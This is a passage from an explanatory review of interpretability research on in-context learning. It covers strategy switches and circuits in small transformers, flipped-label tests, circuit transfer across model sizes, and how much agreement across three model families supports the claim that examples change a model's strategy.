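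Gibson and colleagues compared each network's predictions with all four formulas, using sequences from the training chains and from new chains. They also measured how much the first layer attends to the previous state, how much the second layer attends to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, and how many positions each layer effectively spreads its attention over.

| Strategy | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to |
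|---|---|---|
| Generalise from frequencies | The whole sequence | – |
| Memorise, using frequencies | The whole sequence | – |
| Generalise from transitions | The previous state | States that followed the current state earlier |
| Memorise, using transitions | The previous state | The whole sequence |

(A dash means that the measurement doesn't help to identify the strategy.)

All the networks began by generalising from frequencies. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then started to memorise, first with frequencies and gradually with transitions. Those trained on more chains changed abruptly to generalising from transitions, and some of them later drifted into memorising. Near the threshold, networks trained on the same kind of data with different random starting points either quickly learned to generalise from transitions or still had not after 50,000 steps. So strategies can mix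 in varying degrees, but some changes between them are sharp.

The attention measurements could not have identified the strategies without the formulas. The first two strategies in the table have the same attention pattern, in which the first layer attends to the whole sequence, but they make very different predictions for a chain that wasn't in the training set.

Comparing predictions can't distinguish between strategies that make similar predictions. With many training chains, some networks were close to both frequency predictors, because both predictors gave all ten states fairly similar probabilities.

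Park, Lubana and colleagues tested for one of these differences without a formula by shuffling the states in a sequence, which preserves their frequencies but destroys the information about transitions. If the network's predictions got much worse, it had been relying on transitions. Shuffling works well as a control because the researchers know exactly what it removes from these sequences, whereas they would rarely know what it removes from few-shot examples in ordinary language.

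### Removing connections

The measurements show that certain attention patterns accompany certain predictions, but not that the patterns cause them. To test for causation, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a graph with 23 connections between its parts. They ablated one connection at a time, replacing what it carried with the average over 512 sequences, and recorded how much the predictions changed.

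They kept the most important connections and ablated all the others together, to see whether the remaining circuit was enough. They then removed or added single connections and adjusted the circuits slightly. In the final versions, removing any connection worsened the match with the original network, and adding one improved it little.

The circuit for generalising from transitions contains an induction head, the copying mechanism that Arditi had blamed for the word grids. The head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages over the states that followed. In the circuit for memorising transitions, the first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code, the second layer's attention averages the codes over the whole sequence, and the last MLP uses the average to predict the next state. Gibson and colleagues call this average a task vector because it seems to represent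 which training chain produced the sequence.

They tested this by patching. While the network read a sequence from one chain, they replaced its task vector with the task vector from a sequence generated by another chain. If the interpretation is right, the network should combine its own current state with the other chain's table. The predictions that would result can be calculated exactly, and the network's predictions closely matched them.

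The researchers linked diffuse attention in the second layer to the predictions of a particular formula, showed that the circuit depended on it, and changed its output to get the same formula's predictions for a different chain. Jang and colleagues have no comparable evidence that converging hidden states reflect a change of strategy.

The circuits were less clear in networks that memorised 64 or 128 chains. There, the circuit for memorising transitions performed poorly on its own, and recovering the network's performance required many more connections. Patching still had the predicted effect, so the task vector probably played the same role, but other parts of the network contributed in ways that the simple circuit leaves out.

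### Two mechanisms for the same predictions

The circuit that memorises transitions can also generalise. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified network with no induction head that could only average codes for pairs of states. When they trained it on enough different chains, it predicted new ones almost as well as possible. The task vector needed at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold all 10 × 10 transition probabilities.

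They also forced the second layer of full transformers to attend equally to every position, which rules out an induction head. These networks, too, learned to generalise from transitions when their hidden states were large enough. Second-layer attention to the whole sequence was a sign of memorising in the ordinary networks, but here it is forced, so it can't be used to determine whether a network memorises or generalises.

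Two networks can have different attention patterns and very different activations while making nearly the same predictions. If a strategy is defined by the answers it produces, they use the same one, although their different mechanisms might lead to different predictions on inputs unlike those tested.

The ordinary transformers used an induction head to generalise. The alternative mechanism appeared only when the researchers made an induction head impossible, so it is unclear how often a network would develop the alternative by itself.

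### Changing the training and changing the prompt

In these experiments, the strategy changes mostly because the training changes. Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal rate, which roughly doubled the number of chains at which networks began to generalise. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that a context-based strategy that normally fades with further training persisted when the query item exactly matched an example in the context. In both cases, networks with different strategies also have different weights, whereas few-shot prompting does not change the weights.

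In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the weight on memorising depends on the number of training steps and tasks, but not on the prompt. A longer series of draws changes each predictor's estimate for the next ball, as in the table of red and blue balls, but doesn't shift weight from one predictor to the other. Wurgaft and colleagues list changes of behaviour within a prompt as a subject for future work.

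There is some evidence that the prompt can have this effect too. Park, Lubana and colleagues report that changing only the length of the context sometimes changed which of the four strategies dominated. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applied a similar account to Llama-3.1-8B, where N is the number of examples in the prompt instead of the number of training steps. The model's behaviour followed the predicted S-shaped curve as N rose, and steering its activations shifted the curve.

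A model's answers can change as examples accumulate without a change of strategy. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer trained on several families of tasks needed only a few examples to predict almost as well as a predictor that had been told the right family. Its predictions closely tracked a formula that weighs every family by the evidence, so it could be described as following one strategy throughout while the evidence changed. It could equally be described as switching to the strategy for the right family. Which description is right depends on whether the whole procedure counts as one strategy or each family counts as a separate one.

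A small transformer could provide a more direct test. Gibson and colleagues saved their networks at many points in training, including some at which a network was between generalising and memorising. Researchers could keep the weights of one of these intermediate networks fixed and give it sequences of different lengths. If longer sequences moved its predictions from one formula towards the other, and the attention measurements moved with them, the prompt would have caused a strategy switch in a network whose strategies were already known. Researchers could then patch the task vector to see whether it was responsible for the switch.

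The networks in these studies are tiny. Gibson and colleagues' main networks have two layers and hidden states of 64 numbers, compared with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Wurgaft and colleagues also used hidden states of 64 numbers, with one attention head per layer.

The list of candidate strategies is also fixed before the comparison starts. Wurgaft and colleagues left out the earliest part of training because neither of their predictors described it well. In the regression task, for instance, a model may begin by giving the same average answer to every question. They could recognise this as a third strategy because the task is simple. With a language model solving science problems, a large distance from both the law and the fitted line would show that the list was missing a strategy, but not which one.

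## From small models to large ones, and agreement across architectures

Jang and colleagues want to explain GPT-5.2's answers, but they measured hidden states in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They argue that "the directional consistency across three architectures" nonetheless supports their account. Their argument requires two inferences, one from activations in small models to behaviour in a much larger one, and another from agreement among three models to the truth of an explanation. Either inference could fail on its own. The small models might really switch strategy while GPT-5.2 works differently, or all four models might show the same convergence because of the prompt format.

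### How size changes the use of examples

Older evidence also suggests that model size matters. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with flipped labels, such as "negative" for a positive film review. A model that relies on its training will keep answering correctly, while one that follows the examples will answer incorrectly. When all the labels were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent to 22.5 per cent. Reversing every answer would have reduced it to 9.7 per cent. Small models' accuracy fell only slightly.

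Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior associations emerges with size. But they counted every GPT-3 model as small, including one with about 175 billion parameters, because all of them behaved alike. That makes the conclusion partly circular. Their cleanest comparison used Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, which shared training data and procedure. With flipped labels, accuracy in this family fell as low as 31 per cent. The instruction-tuned versions never did worse than guessing, so instruction tuning can cancel out an effect of size.

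Those models are now old. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, including versions of the three that Jang and colleagues used. The headline result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but every model had to score zero because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and these always differ.

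With eight examples whose labels were flipped, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label on about 52 per cent of film reviews. Its accuracy on one set of reviews was 47 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent when the examples were correctly labelled. Wei and colleagues' small models changed much less, even though their prompts had 32 examples for each two-label task. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how models from different generations will respond to flipped labels.

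A fall in accuracy also doesn't mean a model has adopted the new rule. On news topics, Llama gave the true label 44 per cent of the time and the flipped label 21 per cent, so 35 per cent of its answers matched neither. A model could likewise stop applying the law of cooling without starting to fit a line.

In all these tests, the examples contradict what the model learned in training, whereas Jang and colleagues' examples agree with it. If larger models generally follow examples more, the shift may be larger in GPT-5.2 than in the small models. But larger models also tend to have learned the laws better, which could make them depend less on examples. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

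### Which attention heads matter at which size

Models of different sizes can also learn from examples in different ways. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads, which copy text from earlier in the prompt, with function-vector heads, which represent the task.

They gave each model ten examples, replaced the output of the highest-scoring heads of one kind with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Because many heads score fairly high on both measures, they also tried removing induction heads while keeping the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, and the reverse.

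In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally. This did not hold in models with more than a billion parameters, where removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, but removing induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads lowered it only about as much as removing random heads did.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which proposed induction heads as the main mechanism, had noted that its evidence was weaker for large models. But Yin and Steinhardt attribute the disagreement more to the choice of measure than to model size. The earlier work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and on that measure induction heads matter more in all but the smallest models. The trend Yin and Steinhardt found also stops at 7 billion parameters, about the size of the models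 Jang and colleagues studied.

Comparing models from different families makes it harder to isolate the effect of size. Farahani and colleagues found that steering between copying and recall worked much less well in OLMo-2-1B than in two Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. They suggested that scale might be the reason, but OLMo also comes from a different developer than Gemma.

### Transferring a circuit to a larger model

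A circuit is the set of components that a model relies on for a task. If circuits in small models predicted circuits in larger ones, researchers could learn about a large model from a small one. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this by scoring each component's importance in a small model and learning a mapping from those scores to the components of a larger one.

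To evaluate a predicted circuit C, they kept its activations and replaced all the others with activations from a corrupted prompt. They then calculated its faithfulness:

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is performance on the task, and m(∅) is performance when every activation comes from the corrupted prompt. A circuit that performs as well as the full model has a faithfulness of 1. The table gives the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size for multiple-choice questions. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the learned mapping's advantage over a random mapping divided by the direct analysis's advantage over a random mapping.

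| Small model → larger model | Random mapping | Learned mapping | Direct analysis of the larger model | Reported recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
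| Qwen2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The Qwen results are weak, because a random mapping already gets 22 to 25 per cent of the direct score and the learned mapping adds little to that. The 103 per cent recovery rate for Llama is also less impressive than it looks, because direct analysis did badly in the 3B model. The circuits transferred from the 1B model scored about the same in the 3B model as in the 8B model (0.48 and 0.51).

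Even perfect transfer would not help with GPT-5.2, because learning the mapping requires interventions on the larger model. The method could reduce the work of analysing a large model, but only for researchers with access to its activations. Shao and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and they note that most circuit research stops around that size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested models only up to 4 billion parameters and leaves open whether its results hold for larger ones.

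### Measuring activations and answers in one family

The most direct way to bridge the gap would be to measure activations and answers in the same models, across a family with many sizes such as Qwen2.5, which ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Researchers would first find the tasks that each model can solve without examples. On those tasks, they would measure how much adding examples makes the model's hidden states converge, compared with control prompts, and how far its answers on the same problems move from the law's prediction towards the fitted line's. They could then test whether the smaller models' results predict those of the largest. If the answers of larger models moved further towards the line while convergence stayed the same, convergence would be a poor measure of strategy even within one family.

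When a study compares only one model of each size, a difference between them could still be due to chance in training. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine training runs of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Heads that attend to the preceding token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in all of the runs, and somewhat earlier in larger models. The layers containing these heads varied much more between runs than the timing did. So only some properties of a mechanism may carry over to other models, and researchers need repeated runs to tell which.

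GPT-5.2 is closed, so the last step would have to rely on a large open model that behaves like it on the tasks in question. Examples lowered economics accuracy in all four large models that Jang and colleagues tested, but in chemistry they lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 6.2 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 5.3. Jang and colleagues also classified written solutions only for GPT-5.2, so their results don't show whether the other three models changed strategy too.

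### Three families, one architecture

Qwen, Mistral and Llama are model families from different developers, with different vocabularies, but they share one architecture, the decoder-only transformer. Jang and colleagues also gave all three the same problems and took the same measurement at the last token of the final layer. If the prompts affect that measurement for reasons unrelated to strategy, they are likely to do so in all three models.

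Of the 30 pairs, 25 converged, but this count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each model's ten distances come from only five centroids, so moving one centroid changes four distances. If only geoscience moved towards the other sciences, four of a model's pairs would converge. All 12 pairs with geoscience converged, as did 13 of the other 18.

In all three models, geoscience and chemistry converged most, followed by geoscience and physics, then geoscience and economics, while economics and biology moved apart. Across the ten pairs, the distance ratios of any two models correlate at 0.91 to 0.94 (calculated from Jang and colleagues' published figures). Unrelated quirks of three models would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the cause is almost certainly something they share. It could be the prompts, which are the same for all three, or similar knowledge of textbook science.

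### What agreement does to the odds

How much agreement should count depends on how likely the result would be if the explanation were wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's hidden states converge with probability 0.9 if it switches strategy, and with probability 0.8 if it only responds to the repeated format. If the three results are independent given either explanation, three agreements multiply the odds in favour of a strategy switch by

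$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^3\approx 1.42$$

Someone who started with even odds would now think a switch about 59 per cent likely. If the format effect produced convergence with probability only 0.3, the same three agreements would multiply the odds by

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^3=27$$

and the probability of a switch would rise to about 96 per cent. With the first pair of numbers, it would take 28 independent models to get that far. A control prompt that ruled out most format effects would be much more useful than another 25 models.

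Nobody has measured these probabilities, but 0.8 is more plausible than 0.3 for the format effect because the text that the ten-shot prompts share could produce the average convergence by itself.

Both calculations assume independence, which is too generous. Keep the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for the first model, but suppose that once it converges, each of the others follows with probability 0.95 under a strategy switch and 0.8 under a format effect. This is reasonable if the models respond to format in similar ways. The odds then increase by a factor of

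$$\frac{0.9}{0.3}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.8}\right)^2\approx 4.2$$

instead of 27. If the three results always went together, the second and third models would add nothing and the factor would be 3. In the case with 0.9 and 0.8, it would fall from 1.42 to 1.125.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest dataset covers 349 models, found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer, the same base architecture or similar sizes. Jang and colleagues' three models come from different developers but use the same general type of network and are close in size.

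*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and suggests shared training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as causes. This is weaker evidence of dependence because the researchers defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. Both studies also concern the models' answers, and their hidden states could be more or less alike than their answers.

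### Where replication helps

A result from Qwen alone might have come from an accident of its training, the way it splits numbers into tokens, or an unusual final layer. Those explanations are much less likely now that Mistral and Llama show nearly the same pattern.

Replication is more informative when the new test doesn't share the weaknesses of the old one. Jang and colleagues' log-probability test used the same three models but measured a shift from the law's answer towards the linear fit's. A repeated format could bring centroids together without having that effect. Suppose the second test has a probability of 0.8 under a strategy switch and 0.4 under a format effect. It then doubles the odds, which is about as much as six more independent models would do at 0.9 against 0.8. (The format of the numbers might still affect both tests.)

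Replicating the result across substantially different architectures would also help. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* compared two state-space models, Mamba-1.4B and Mamba2-1.3B, with transformers from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, all with around a billion parameters so that size would not explain the differences. A similar comparison could test whether hidden states for different sciences converge in models that don't use attention. The models would need to be able to solve the problems. Ovcharov's one state-space model, Falcon Mamba, gave no valid answers, so its small activation shift doesn't help answer this question.

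### The same answers by different means

Agreement in outputs doesn't show that models share a mechanism. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token. In one task, the models had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". All three preferred the correct name to the other on at least 99.6 per cent of 500 prompts.

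Xu then removed groups of attention heads with different attention patterns. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of prompts on which the model's top choice was the correct name.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the preceding token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Attend to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |

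The most important heads differed in each model. Pythia has heads that attend strongly to the correct name, but removing them slightly improved its accuracy. A head's attention pattern can therefore look right for a task even when removing the head doesn't reduce accuracy. Similarly, Nadaf found that steering worked about equally well in Llama, Gemma and Mistral but substantially changed later hidden states only in Mistral.

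Xu tested one model of each kind, so the differences could come from training data, architecture or chance. Some could also come from the wording of the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for differently worded versions of the same task within a single model. The average overlap between the circuits' most important connections was only 0.30 to 0.66, where 1 means identical. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with one version recovered 39 per cent of performance on another version, compared with 93 per cent for a circuit found with that other version. Differences between models therefore need to be compared with differences between prompt wordings within each model.

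### What a test of sameness needs

It also has to be clear what "the same" means. Trott distinguishes five ways in which mechanisms in different models can correspond:

- They perform the same function.
- They sit in similar positions in the network.
- They develop at similar points in training.
- They interact with other components in similar ways.
- They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

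Jang and colleagues' three models agree on a geometric change, which is closest to the last of these, but the conclusion is about function.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that compares models directly. They define an interpretation as a description of the algorithm a network carries out. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Because it's impossible to list every such network, they generate samples by altering components outside a model's circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm.

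They then check whether a model's hidden states are more similar to those of its own altered version or to those of the other model. They measure similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one set of hidden states into the other. Each round makes one comparison from each model's side. If s is the number of times the model's own version is at least as close over n rounds, the score is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

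With 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If a model's own version is closer in all 200, the score is 0, and the models appear to use different algorithms. If it is closer in 100, the score is 1, and the two models can't be told apart by their hidden states. If it is closer in 150, the score is 0.5.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged 0.01. Judged only by their answers, all 600 networks follow nearly the same strategy, but the test could still distinguish their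 algorithms.

They then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, using the same kind of name task as Xu. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 within one and 0.92 within the other. Earlier circuit studies had also found different mechanisms in GPT-2 and Pythia. This is some evidence that mechanisms can persist across sizes within a family. It also shows why agreement between families needs testing, since GPT-2 and Pythia differed even though both are decoder-only transformers.

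However, the two families differ in more than their mechanism for this task. Models with the same training data may have similar hidden states whatever algorithm they use, which could raise the scores within each family. A better test would compare families that share a mechanism, or models within one family that use different mechanisms. The method also requires a circuit for each model, so researchers can't apply it to hidden states alone.

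Sun and Toneva also used the method to compare two tasks within GPT-2. Researchers could likewise use it to compare a model answering cooling questions without examples and after cooling examples. They would need a control with examples from other tasks, and a case where they know the strategy has changed, such as a prompt that tells the model to draw a straight line and produces answers that follow it. If cooling examples lowered the score about as much as that instruction did, and the control examples did not, this would be good evidence of a change in mechanism. Repeating the comparison in Qwen, Mistral and Llama would test whether the change happens in all three, and comparing their few-shot circuits would test whether they change to the same mechanism.
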